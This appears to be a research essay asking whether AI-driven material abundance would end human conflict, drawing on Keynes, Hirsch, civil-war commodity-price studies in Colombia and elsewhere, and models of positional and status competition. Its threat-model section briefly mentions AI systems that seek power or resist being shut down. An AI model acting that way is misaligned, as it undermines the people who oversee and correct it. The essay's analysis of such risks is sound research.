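# Which human conflicts persist under material abundance, and what they imply for AI threat models

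## The claim that abundance ends conflict, and how to test it

Material abundance is a state in which everyone can have food, housing, health care and ordinary manufactured goods at negligible cost. No society has reached it. The heads of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies expect AI to make something like it possible. Some people infer that human conflict would then fade, because so much of it has been about who gets what.

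Whether abundance ends conflict matters to anyone planning against harms from AI, because many of those harms start with a person or government that wants something badly enough to hurt others for it. If abundance satisfies most of those wants, the harms will shrink without further effort once it arrives, but otherwise people will continue the same conflicts with much better tools.

### Who promises plenty, and who promises peace

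In its strongest form, the argument starts from the claim that people fight over scarce things. Once machines can do nearly all work, most goods cost little more than the energy and materials in them, so seizing a neighbour's share gains almost nothing. People who live well also have more to lose by fighting, and a rich government can cheaply compensate the losers of a dispute. Finally, deprivation breeds fear and resentment, which extremist movements draw on, so abundance should ease even conflicts that look religious or national. Without this last step, the argument covers only conflicts over goods.

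Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has promised abundance for years. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero, leaving enough wealth for everyone's needs "if we as a society manage it responsibly". He proposed taxing companies and land and distributing the proceeds, which he thought could make society "much less divisive". This is about as close as he has come to promising peace, and he credits the tax policy more than the wealth itself.

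In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that he expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with those two and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. To reassure readers about jobs, he also wrote that people are "hard-wired to care about other people and what they think and do". That is also a reason to expect rivalry for esteem to outlast scarcity.

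Altman sounded more worried in 2026. In March he acknowledged that AI was upsetting the balance between labour and capital and that nobody knew what to do about it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). In a July interview he said the central struggle of the age was between AI authoritarianism and freedom (茄子, 2026, *奥尔特曼最新访谈*), which amounts to a forecast of conflict over power in the period when goods are supposed to become cheap. On a podcast released on 6 December, he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances beyond human understanding and control. He also wants governments to limit how far AI outstrips people (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) still describes abundance as part of the company's mission and of the economic engine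 behind its business.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, comes closest to the stronger claim. He told Wired that "if everything goes well", the world should enter "an era of radical abundance", a line that Fortune (2025) repeated. Some weeks later he described a mechanism on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). Nearly free energy from fusion and sunlight would make desalinated water cheap and turn seawater into rocket fuel, and cheap rockets would open up asteroid mining. Life would then be "not zero-sum", so one side's gain would no longer have to be another's loss. His example was a forest that tigers and villagers both need.

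Hassabis immediately qualified this, saying that ending scarcity would remove one big source of conflict but that "other human foibles" would remain. When Fridman brought up people's habit of starting trouble with their neighbours, Hassabis talked about football, which he thinks turns a tribal need to belong into something harmless. So he expects the need itself to persist. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he still hoped for a point at which resources no longer limit human progress, but he left open what values people would live by and described the AI field as caught in an intense commercial and geopolitical race.

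Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models, predicted in 2023 that there would be "no scarcity" and that "everyone can have whatever goods and services they want". The quoted prediction, which appears in the economist Betsey Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, covers goods and services but does not mention peace.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects the claim that abundance ends conflict. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is highly optimistic about growth and includes a "dream scenario" of 20% a year in the developing world. Yet he writes that even if disease, poverty and inequality all fall sharply, "humans are still a threat to each other." He calls the trend from development to democracy and peace "very loose". His examples include Europeans who thought in 1900 that they had put war behind them, and American officials who expected trade to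 liberalise China. He does accept that better lives should, other things equal, favour democracy, because fear and resentment help sustain authoritarianism, and that better mental health might ease problems that seem political.

None of the four has promised peace. The full claim, that abundance ends conflict, is easier to find among its critics. The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays on how AI could strip ordinary people of bargaining power, attributes to unnamed optimists the hope that abundance will "wash away all other issues". It answers that neither competition nor greed has an "intrinsic stopping point", and that geopolitical tensions have risen at a time of record wealth. This is a weak refutation, since record average wealth coexists with a great deal of poverty. The claim still deserves a proper test, partly because a phrase like "not zero-sum" naturally suggests it, and partly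 because even Amodei half accepts a weaker version, that richer people fight less.

### What Keynes had already conceded

In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs from relative ones. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs lifts them above others. Keynes thought that growth could satisfy absolute needs within a century, but that relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living.

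In a group of a hundred people, the ranks run from 1 to 100 however rich the group becomes, and nobody can move up unless someone else moves down. Multiplying everyone's income by ten would not change the contest for first place.

Keynes expected the economic problem to be solvable only "assuming no important wars" and no important growth in population, a condition that people tend to forget. If peace is a condition for abundance, a chart on which rich countries look peaceful doesn't show that wealth brings peace, since the peace may have produced the wealth.

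### Sorting conflicts by what is at stake

Keynes's two classes are too coarse for real disputes. A finer sorting asks what each side would have to receive before it stopped fighting.

| What is at stake | A typical dispute | What plenty alone should do |
|---|---|---|
| Subsistence | Herders and farmers at a shrinking well | End most of it |
| Capturable wealth: wealth that whoever controls a territory or a state can take | Militias at an oil field | Depends on whether the prize loses or gains value |
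| Fixed-supply goods, of which no more can be made, and positional goods, whose value depends on others having less | Two heirs and one house | Little, and rivals may bid more |
| Status, meaning rank or esteem | Rival clans, rival officers | Nothing directly |
| Values, including sacred values, which their holders refuse to trade for any material benefit | A holy site, a law on abortion | Nothing directly; perhaps something through fear and resentment |
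| Power over people and institutions | A coup | Unclear |

The right-hand column contains guesses from first principles, and some could easily be wrong. For example, people may give their values more weight once they worry less about money, in which case abundance would intensify disputes over values.

Most real conflicts also involve several stakes at once. In Hassabis's forest example, cheap materials and food may settle the matter if the villagers want timber and farmland. But if their grandparents are buried there, the forest is a fixed-supply good, and possibly a sacred one, that material abundance can't replace.

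### Motive, means and openings

Three risks from AI depend on how people behave once they have what they need. Persuasion changes minds through open argument or evidence, and becomes a risk when a few actors can do it on a huge scale. Manipulation changes minds by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Power-seeking is an attempt by a human using AI, or by an AI system itself, to gain control over people, institutions or resources.

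AI developers already plan for some of this. AiNews' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework With New AI Risk Domains* reports that Google DeepMind added a danger threshold for models that could shift beliefs and behaviour at scale, and broadened its focus to include systems that could resist being shut down.

In security planning, a threat model describes who could cause a harm, their motive, their means, and the openings, or weaknesses in safeguards, that they could exploit. Material abundance mainly affects motive, while AI affects means and openings whether or not motive changes.

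Suppose a commander wants to hold a province by force and needs five thousand fighters, most of whom join for the pay. The opportunity cost of fighting is what a recruit gives up by joining, chiefly the wages of a civilian job. Under abundance, the commander's pay buys nothing that recruits cannot have at home, so few sign up and the plan fails. Abundance therefore helps peace for as long as the commander needs recruits.

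The peace could end if the commander no longer needs recruits. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei points out that autocracies today depend on humans to carry out their orders, and humans balk at some orders, but armed drones under AI control would not. The recruits would still have no motive to fight, but the commander's motive wouldn't have changed, and he could act on it without relying on soldiers who might refuse. An analyst who tracked only the recruits' motive would miss this danger and rate the province as safer.

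The same trade-off applies to individuals. In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) suggested, as good news, that in a decade everyone on earth might be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today. But if abundance cut the number of people who wish to commit some atrocity by nine tenths, while AI multiplied the share of them able to carry it out by a hundred, the number who both wish to and can would rise tenfold. These numbers are invented, and the multiplication is crude because motive and means affect each other, but the example gives a sense of how far motive would have to fall to offset the increase in means.

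### What can count as evidence

Researchers have no abundant society to observe, so they rely on substitutes. Natural experiments are the best of these for establishing cause. In a natural experiment, an event outside anyone's control, such as a lottery draw or a jump in the price of coffee, makes some people richer but not others like them. The sums are usually modest, though, and the rest of society doesn't change. In field experiments, researchers randomly assign an offer or a message in a real setting, typically over weeks and with low stakes.

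Case histories capture the full mix of motives in one group, but they are subject to selection bias. A well-off sect that committed murder proves that such violence can happen but is very weak evidence of how often it does. Surveys record what people say they value, which may differ from what they would fight for. Only formal models can describe an economy that needs no human labour, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

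Rich countries are a poor stand-in for material abundance. Stevenson finds that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income in rich and poor countries alike, so equal percentage gains in income go with roughly equal gains in satisfaction. Amodei puts income per head at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, a ratio of 37.5. If Stevenson's curve held far beyond the data, American income would have to multiply by 37.5 again, to about $2.8 million a head, for the same gain in satisfaction. She does not rule out a ceiling, but she sees no clear sign of one yet.

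Rich countries also still have plenty of insecurity and inequality. American income gains have gone disproportionately to the top, and since the early 1990s a growing share of Americans have described themselves as "not too happy". Stevenson gives a starker historical example from Britain, where output per head rose between 1760 and 1840 while real wages barely moved. A country can therefore become much richer for two generations without most of its people coming close to abundance.

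When a wealthy country has riots or political murders, a defender of the claim that abundance ends conflict can reply that the people involved were never secure. Peace in a wealthy country is also hard to interpret, because courts, police and an ageing population may explain it just as well as wealth does.

One of Stevenson's findings is suggestive evidence against the claim. Across 132 nations, people in poorer countries were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose, a gap that the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener traced to religion. Income apparently does little to give people meaning, and they may look for it in a cause. However, these data cover well-being and don't measure violence.

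Better evidence comes from people whose material needs are already comfortably met, such as lottery winners or citizens of oil monarchies. Because these cases differ so much, it helps to ask the same three questions about each. What was at stake, meaning what would have made the parties stop? How did the conflict change as the people in it grew richer, compared with conflicts among similar people who did not? Which part of which threat model does the answer bear on? For example, a study of fighters' wages provides evidence about followers' motives, but almost none about their leaders' motives and none about what either group could do with a drone swarm.

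## Commodity prices and civil war: when prosperity reduces fighting

The best evidence that prosperity reduces conflict comes from civil wars. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) counted 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, which killed at least 16.2 million people, about five times as many as wars between states. Poor countries were by far the most at risk. An ethnically diverse country at the eightieth percentile of income had about a 5% chance of a civil war starting in the next five years, compared with 15% for a much more homogeneous country at the twentieth percentile. The richest fifth of countries were "practically immune", whatever their ethnic make-up.

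The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler had found a similar pattern in about 45 civil wars since 1960. Economic conditions predicted war better than measures of grievance did. They first attributed this to rebels' greed, and later to their opportunity to find money and recruits.

None of this settles whether wealth causes peace, since peace may have produced the wealth. Measuring income a year before a war solves only part of the problem, because investors may leave well before the fighting starts. Income also correlates with many other things. Fearon and Laitin list three ways low income could lead to war: the state has weak police and soldiers, it has few roads into the countryside, and young men have little to lose by joining a guerrilla band. They think the state's weakness matters most, partly because male schooling and the share of young men in the population predict war less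 well than income does, though they admit this is not conclusive. If they are right, competent policing would do more for peace than higher personal incomes.

The immunity of rich countries also has a limit. When Fearon and Laitin count colonial wars, France is one of the three most war-prone states in their data, with six outbreaks. Those wars took place in its empire, far from the prosperous population at home.

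### Wages, prizes and the choice to fight

Economists study sudden changes in the price of what a region produces to separate the effect of recruits' wages from everything else that comes with wealth. Such a change can affect fighting in two opposite ways.

When the price of a crop rises, farmers want more pickers and pay them more. This raises the opportunity cost of fighting, so militias find fewer recruits. But a higher price also makes the harvest, and any tax on it, more worth stealing, an effect economists call rapacity. The net effect on fighting should depend on how much labour the product needs. Coffee needs a lot, so much of a price rise reaches workers, whereas oil needs little, so most of the gain goes to owners and governments, and armed groups can try to take it from them.

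Dube and Vargas (2008), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, put this into a simple model, which they took from the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó. An economy has L people, of whom F fight and the rest work for a wage w. Owners of capital earn R in total. The fighters steal a share S of everything produced and split it equally, and each extra fighter adds less to S than the one before. People switch between working and fighting until both pay the same:

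(S/F) × [R + w(L − F)] = (1 − S) × w

The left side is a fighter's takings and the right side is what a worker keeps after the theft. Dividing by w and cancelling leaves a shorter condition:

F/S = L + R/w

Because each additional fighter adds less to S, F/S rises with F. The number of fighters therefore depends on R/w, the income from capital measured in wages. In an invented village of 100 people where S is 0.02 times the square root of F, 9 people fight if capital income equals 50 wages, and 36 fight if it equals 200.

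If every income in the village doubles, R/w stays the same, and so does the number of fighters. In this model, the amount of fighting depends on whether wages keep up with the wealth that someone could steal, not on growth itself.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia exports both coffee and oil, and for decades left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government fought a civil war there. Dube and Vargas Duque (2013) followed 978 municipalities from 1988 to 2005, using a record of more than 21,000 violent episodes drawn from newspapers and a network of Catholic priests. They asked whether violence rose more in places that produced more coffee when the coffee price fell, and more in places that produced more oil when the oil price rose.

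Colombia exports enough coffee to move the world price, so war in its coffee districts could have caused the price changes. To rule this out, the two economists used only price movements that came from exports by Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia. They also used rainfall and temperature to predict where coffee grows, since farmers might have planted less of it in violent places.

Between 1997 and 2003, the price paid to Colombian coffee growers fell by 0.68 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly half. The average coffee municipality had 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks, 22% more clashes and 14% more casualties than it would have had if violence had followed the same trend as in municipalities that grew no coffee. This amounts to about 1,000 additional deaths over the coffee crisis. Wages and working hours also fell more in coffee municipalities, as the opportunity-cost account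 predicts, although the wage estimate is only marginally significant.

Oil had the opposite effect. Its price nearly quadrupled between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 14% in the average oil municipality. Wages there did not change detectably, but local government revenue rose, and so did paramilitary kidnappings of politicians and community leaders. In one municipality, paramilitaries made officials award contracts to chosen firms and took 30% from the firms. They also stole oil by drilling into pipelines.

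The oil result is the weaker of the two. Only 39 municipalities in the sample produced oil, and the 14% increase amounts to 0.08 extra attacks per municipality over eight years. Guerrilla attacks, clashes and casualties showed no significant change. Dube and Vargas Duque think this is because paramilitaries already dominated the oil areas. They found a matching pattern in coal and gold regions, where guerrillas dominated and higher prices brought more guerrilla attacks.

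The evidence is against several other explanations of the coffee result. Satellite images do not show farmers switching to coca, the raw material of cocaine, which could have brought the drug war to the coffee districts. The result also holds when the two economists exclude every municipality recorded as growing coca. The army did not abandon the coffee districts either, and government attacks there increased. Anger at falling incomes is harder to separate from the need for a wage, but Nelson (2023), who studied coffee income and individual rebel groups, found no support for grievance as an alternative explanation in Colombia.

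Nobody has a direct count of recruits, so the evidence linking wages to enlistment is indirect, but the link is plausible. Paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the minimum wage. The FARC, the largest guerrilla group, usually paid no regular wage but gave its members food and clothing, which former fighters said could draw people in when times were bad.

### Forty-six natural experiments

Studies of places other than Colombia have reached conflicting results. In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021) tried to find out which results hold generally. From 3,346 records, they kept 46 studies that, like the Colombian one, used price changes that originated outside the region and compared producers with non-producers.

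To compare the studies, they expressed the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much prices and conflict usually vary. They could do this for 37 of the 46 studies, which supplied 88 estimates, and they reanalyzed 32 with the same equation. The table gives the results from Blair and colleagues' 2020 draft. A negative number means that higher prices reduced conflict. The first column of results averages the studies in the sample. The second allows the true effect to differ from place to place, so it is the better guide to a place nobody has studied.

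| Commodity | Average in the sample | Average allowing for differences between places | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | −0.021 | −0.009 (not significant) | 45 |
| Oil and gas | +0.010 | +0.010 | 13 |
| Minerals mined by hand, such as river diamonds | +0.004 | +0.004 (marginal) | 16 |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 0.000 (not significant) | +0.003 (not significant) | 4 |
| All types together | −0.001 (not significant) | +0.004 (not significant) | 88 |

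The overall average is close to zero because the effects of different commodities cancel out, so it would not help a government plan for higher commodity prices in general.

War is rare in most places and years, so even changes as small as these can be a large share of the violence. If we apply the farm estimate to the coffee districts of Peru and Colombia, it implies that a 190% rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 cut attacks there by 55%.

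The oil result holds up in both columns, unlike the farm result. Some of the exceptions still fit the theory. In one study, higher banana prices worsened conflict where large plantations grew the fruit, but not where small, labour-intensive farms did. So who gets the money may matter more than whether the commodity is a farm product. The null result for commercial mines rests on four estimates, but Blair and colleagues offer a sensible reason for it. Rebels can sell river diamonds without much equipment, whereas a commercial mine is useless to them without engineers and a way to ship tons of ore.

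### Do farm prices prevent whole wars?

A militia that recruits a few more labourers may carry out more attacks in a war already under way, but until recently the evidence suggested that the same mechanism doesn't start wars. The economists Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman concluded in 2014 that price shocks have "no effect on new conflict, even large shocks in high-risk nations".

Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, disputes this for farm prices, using Bazzi and Blattman's data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. A civil war here means at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Bazzi and Blattman combined the prices of each country's exports into an index, weighting each price by the product's share of exports in recent years. Ciccone objects that because these weights change over time, the index can change even when world prices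 do not. If unrest stops a country's coffee harvest but not its cotton harvest, coffee's weight falls, and the index changes because of the unrest it is supposed to explain.

When the weights in the price index were held fixed, a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices over three years reduced the risk of a new civil war by about 30%. In sub-Saharan Africa after 1980, it reduced the risk by around 60%, from a baseline of 2.6% a year. These effects were generally more than twice as large as the estimates with changing weights, which were not statistically significant.

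In sub-Saharan Africa over the whole period, though, both methods estimate an effect in the same direction and their margins of error overlap, so the gap between their results is smaller than "effect" versus "no effect" suggests. An index that follows only each country's main farm export also gives no significant result for the full global sample. Ciccone's argument for fixed weights is sound and makes an effect on new wars more likely than not, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

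### Whether AI resembles coffee or oil

Coffee became abundant in the late 1990s as Brazil and Vietnam grew much more of it. The lower price helped coffee drinkers around the world, but violence rose in the Colombian districts that lived by growing it. When a good becomes cheaper, the people who sell it lose income.

Nobody has observed an economy run by AI, so applying the price studies to AI requires inference, but the direction of the effect is fairly clear. If AI does most of the work, the wages most people earn by selling their labour fall relative to the income from machines, so R/w rises, as it does in an oil boom. In the invented village, cutting wages to a quarter of their original level while capital earns the same raises the number of fighters from 9 to 36.

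Sharing the gains widely could prevent this, depending on how it is done. In the model, a dividend that everyone receives, including fighters, does not change the choice between working and fighting. A dividend deters fighting only if people lose it when they join an armed group, or if living comfortably makes them unwilling to risk their lives for extra money.

How easily someone can seize the wealth matters too. Ciccone cites a study of 132 countries in which higher oil prices escalated conflict where the oil lay onshore and reduced it where the oil lay offshore, out of most rebels' reach. A data centre that depends on imported chips and specialist staff is probably more like a commercial mine or an offshore rig than a riverbed full of diamonds. A militia could occupy the building and earn little from it. But whoever controls the government controls the taxes that AI companies pay. AI wealth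 may therefore give rebels in the countryside less to fight for but make control of the state more valuable.

The most serious objection is that all these studies concern people far poorer than they would be under abundance. The countries in the meta-analysis were on average 40% as wealthy as the world at large. A coffee picker who loses half of a small wage may need the militia's food, but someone with a guaranteed home, meals and health care does not, even if the market wage is zero. Strong states could stop the people who still volunteered to fight. Rebels start out weak and survive by hiding, as Fearon and Laitin point out, and AI surveillance would make hiding much harder. On this view, the richest fifth of countries is a better guide to an abundant future than Colombian coffee districts.

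This objection is largely convincing for rural guerrilla war, but it depends on the income staying secure. Colombia's coffee growers had a guaranteed minimum price, which their national federation paid from a common fund. The collapse in world prices bankrupted the fund, and the federation abandoned the guarantee in 2001, when growers needed it most. A guaranteed income from AI would likewise last only as long as whoever controls the revenue was able and willing to pay it.

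Wealth doesn't automatically produce a strong state either. Fearon and Laitin argue that oil exporters tend to have weaker administrations than their income would suggest, because rulers who live on oil revenue don't need to build a system for taxing their citizens. Other rentier states may share this problem. Where the state is strong, it protects whoever controls it, which gives ambitious people more reason to want control.

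The model also assumes that stealing takes labour, so neither its result nor the price studies cover a commander who fights with drones instead of recruits.

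## Goods that stay scarce when everything else is cheap

Armed groups in Colombia competed for recruits and oil money. Economic growth can raise wages or pay for new wells, but it cannot make room for more houses on a particular stretch of coast or satisfy everyone's wish to be ahead of others.

*Social Limits to Growth*, a 1976 book by the British economist Fred Hirsch, is about wants of this kind. Hirsch thought once growth had met most people's needs for food, clothing and shelter, they would want things only the rich had enjoyed before, such as a house in a leafy suburb, land for leisure or a leading job. Growth cannot supply those to everyone. People would go back to arguing over who gets what, and Hirsch feared that "Hobbesian strife" would replace the harmony of a growing economy.

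### Scarce in number or scarce by rank

Hirsch called all these things positional goods but never clearly defined the term. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that Hirsch meant goods whose supply is fixed or can grow only a little. The economist Robert Frank later used the term for goods that people value by comparison with what others have, and many economists now follow him.

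A good way to tell fixed-supply goods from positional goods is to imagine a perfect copy. Someone who owns a seaside plot because she likes swimming could still swim if a second beach appeared down the coast, so her plot is a fixed-supply good. A man who values his house for being the largest in the street has a positional good, because he would lose what he values about it if every neighbour built one just as large.

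Housing is usually scarce in two ways. Builders can enlarge every house, but they can't make every house larger than the others or put them all ten minutes from the same park. A town can ease the limit on location by building upward or laying a railway line, so Tyssedal points out that competition for such goods is not strictly zero-sum, although Hirsch described it that way.

The value of a place at an elite university depends more on rank. If good teaching became nearly free, an elite university could in principle admit ten times as many students. Each degree would then be worth less to its holder, because employers use these degrees to pick a few applicants out of many. Some students want the place for the laboratories or the company of other students, and they would lose less.

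Hirsch described three things that can happen when too many people want such a good. If access is open, the good gets crowded, as when a new suburb blocks an older one's view of the countryside. If owners can exclude others, it goes to the highest bidder. If a selection committee chooses who gets it, candidates face a longer obstacle course, spending more years in education to reach jobs that once required fewer. Auctions and obstacle courses both leave most people without the good, but they differ in what happens to the winners' and losers' money.

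### Does cheap production make land dearer?

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that when machines make most goods cheap, people will spend the savings on land and drive up its price only if a certain condition holds.

People in Song's model consume an automated good, a fixed-supply good such as land, and a general resource that also serves as money. Machines turn one unit of the resource into A units of the automated good, so each unit of that good costs 1/A units of the resource and gets cheaper as productivity A rises. In the simplest case, everyone is alike. Suppose each person starts with 10 units of the resource and one plot of land, and puts equal weight on land and the leftover resource, which in this model means spending the same amount on each.

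Let x be the amount of the automated good that each person buys. It costs x/A, which leaves 10 − x/A of the resource. Because people spend as much on land as they keep in leftover resource, and there is one plot each, the price of a plot must be:

p = 10 − x/A

To find x, we need to know how quickly people tire of the automated good. Let the value of one more unit be 2x^(−ρ). If ρ is 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of another unit to a quarter. If ρ is 0.5, it cuts the value by less than a third. People keep buying until one more unit of the resource is worth the same to them spent or kept, which gives:

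10A = x + x^ρ/2

The table solves these two equations for machines that become a hundred times more productive, with A rising from 1 to 100.

| How quickly people tire of the automated good | Amount each person buys | What each person spends on it | Price of a plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly (ρ = 2) | 3.6 → 44 | 3.6 → 0.4 | 6.4 → 9.6 |
| In between (ρ = 1) | 6.7 → 667 | 6.7 → 6.7 | 3.3 → 3.3 |
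| Slowly (ρ = 0.5) | 8.5 → 984 | 8.5 → 9.8 | 1.5 → 0.2 |

The automated good becomes a hundred times cheaper in every row, so the result depends on how much more of it people buy. In the top row they buy about 12 times as much, spend far less on it, and use the savings to bid for land. In the middle row they buy exactly 100 times as much and save nothing. In the bottom row they buy about 115 times as much, so they spend more on it and have less left to bid for land. A world of cheap bread would look like the top row, since people soon have enough bread. If AI mostly produces things that people never tire of, the world could look like the bottom row.

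The price of a plot also cannot rise above 10 units of the resource, because each person would have only that much even if they spent nothing on the automated good. Abundance could therefore push land prices up without limit only if purchasing power grew from some other source.

However, the price of a plot measured in automated goods rises in all three cases. Even in the bottom row it rises from 1.5 units to about 16, and in the top row it rises from 6.4 to about 956. So a government that gives people cheap goods they can't resell does almost nothing to help them buy land.

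In all of these cases each person ends up with one plot. Everyone pays more for land as a buyer and receives more as an owner, so the higher price harms nobody. Who owned the land beforehand matters much more. When people differ in what they own but still weigh land and the leftover resource equally, each person's final share of the land is the average of their initial share and their share of the total purchasing power left after everyone has paid for automated goods. In a town of 100 people and 100 plots, someone with average purchasing power ends up with half a plot if they started with none, and two plots if they started with three. Better machines do not close that gap unless they also change who has purchasing power.

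Equalising land ownership usually reduces overall inequality, but Song gives a case in which it has the opposite effect. If the people with little land have the most purchasing power, the two inequalities offset each other, and giving everyone the same amount of land leaves the difference in purchasing power with nothing to offset it.

Song's model leaves out new construction, which would hold prices down, and any desire to outrank others, which could keep people competing after they had all the goods they wanted. It shows that abundance need not intensify competition for goods in fixed supply, but it can't show the same for positional goods.

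### When everyone spends more and nobody moves up

A land auction transfers the buyer's money to the seller, who can spend it on something else, but the years that candidates spend on an obstacle course go to nobody. Economists usually describe such a contest with a model that goes back to Gordon Tullock, in which rivals spend money or effort on a prize and each rival's chance of winning equals their share of the total.

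Suppose n equal rivals want a prize worth V to each of them. A rival who spends a little more gains a slightly better chance, and stops when the gain no longer covers the cost. If all of them reason this way, each spends:

V(n − 1)/n²

When ten rivals compete for a prize worth 100, each spends 9, and together they use up 90. Each has a one in ten chance of winning, the same as if none had spent anything. On average, a rival gains 10 from the prize and loses 9 trying to win it. They would all be better off if they agreed to spend less, but each would then be tempted to spend a little more than the rest.

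Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, compares competition for rank to a military arms race. He reports that most people would rather live in a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than in a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would also rather have four weeks of holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one. Frank's argument depends on this difference. If people cared about rank equally in housing and leisure, falling behind in leisure would cancel the advantage of a larger house, and there would be no race. Because they care more about rank in housing, they work too much and build houses that are too big.

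The best-known survey on the question is *Is More Always Better?* (1998), by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway. They asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and others earned $25,000. In the second, the respondent earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their income to be ahead. As in Frank's example, position mattered least for holidays.

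This was a hypothetical choice among people at one university, and about half preferred the higher income. Choosing the lower income also doesn't prove that someone values rank for its own sake. A respondent might have reasoned that the person who earns twice as much as others will get the house by the good school, regardless of what respondents were told about prices. Frank makes the same point about real families, who must keep up with local spending on housing or send their children to below-average schools. In these cases rank matters because it gives access to a good in fixed supply, so advising people against envy would not end the competition.

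### Whether wealth makes the races worse

Hirsch expected these contests to matter more as countries grew richer, and several economists have built on the idea. Vlad Tarko's *Polycentric status contests* (2026) starts from the same concern, that rich societies may be less peaceful than many assume if status competition comes to dominate them.

Bosworth and Snower (2021), in *Technological Advance, Social Fragmentation and Welfare*, model how abundance can increase competition for status. Technology makes goods much faster to produce, but it can't do the same for friendship or raising children. People in the model share in the happiness of their own group and compare themselves with outsiders. As goods become plentiful, they gain more from comparison than from fellowship, so they draw their groups more narrowly and have more outsiders to compete with. Growth still gives them useful things,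 but it lowers overall welfare once status goods make up a large enough share of production. A rough calibration for the United Kingdom suggests that this could happen in practice.

The two economists point to signs of narrowing social ties, such as a fall between 1985 and 2004 in the number of people with whom Americans discussed personal matters. Many things other than productivity could explain that fall, and a calibration shows only that an outcome is possible. Even if rising productivity has narrowed social ties, it might not do so in an economy run by AI. The model assumes that relationships take time, and people who no longer had to work would have much more of it.

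Under the contest formula, if everyone's income doubles and people become willing to pay twice as much for first place, spending on the contest doubles but takes the same share of income. That share rises only if people's willingness to pay for rank grows faster than their income.

Surveys can't measure that directly, but they show where people care most about rank, and their results conflict. Corazzini, Esposito and Majorano (2012), in *Reign in hell or serve in heaven?*, questioned 3,883 students in four poor and four rich countries. Students everywhere judged well-being mainly in relative terms, and those in rich countries did so more strongly, as Hirsch would have predicted.

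The largest study, *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026), points the other way. It used Gallup surveys of more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. Among people with the same absolute income, those at the top of their country's income ranking rated their lives nearly one point higher on a ten-point scale than those at the bottom. This link was stronger in poorer countries, more than three times as strong in the most materialistic countries, and about 80% weaker in those where people took part most in civic life.

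These results are compatible with Stevenson's finding that people in richer countries are more satisfied. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues adjusted for national conditions such as economic development, and absolute income also mattered when they left those adjustments out. The correlations can't show that civic life makes people care less about rank. But the sample is much broader than a group of students, and the results give little reason to think that wealth by itself makes rank matter more.

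*Who Compares to Whom?* (Clark and Senik, 2009) reports that, in a survey of about 19,000 workers in 18 European countries, richer people said they compared incomes less. This is weaker evidence than it seems that abundance would make people compare less, because rich people are mostly ahead and may have little to worry about when they compare. If everyone became richer, just as many people would be behind.

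Inequality may matter more than average wealth. Frank describes a cascade in which the richest build bigger houses, which raises the standard of a decent house for the people just below them, and so on down the scale. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase Frank thinks ordinary theories would predict from the growth in the median earner's income. The cascade probably explains only part of this growth, because richer families buy more of the new houses. American counties with more unequal earnings also have more bankruptcies, more divorces and longer commutes. If Frank is right, an AI economy that enriched everyone but greatly widened the gaps would have worse spending races than an equally rich one with smaller gaps.

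### More ladders, or a tax on climbing

People have many status rankings to choose from, so more than one person can come out on top. An essay published by the Cato Institute gives the example of the quarterback of a champion high-school team in a Texas town that loves football. He isn't bothered that a famous professional plays better and earns millions more, because the two are never in the same room. Tarko argues that markets tend to create this variety by breaking the worst status hierarchies into competing ones, while governments often prop up a single official hierarchy. Tarko also argues that markets tend to turn damaging contests into more useful competition for prestige.

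Under the contest formula, if the ten rivals are split into five pairs, each competing for a prize worth 20, the prizes still add up to 100, but each rival spends 5 instead of 9 and total waste falls from 90 to 50. If winning a small contest feels just as good as winning the large one, each of the five prizes is worth 100. The rivals then spend 250 in total to win prizes worth 500, for an average gain of 25 each, compared with 1 in the single contest.

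More status hierarchies can ease competition for esteem, but they do not create more beachfront housing. They also help little if success in one hierarchy, such as wealth, determines who gets the best of everything else. Material abundance might make esteem depend less on money, because people cannot show off with goods that everyone can have. But it could also eliminate jobs, and with them a status hierarchy that works tolerably well. In Clark and Senik's survey, people most often compared themselves with work colleagues, and those who did were happier than those who compared themselves with friends. Without jobs, more people might compare themselves with friends.

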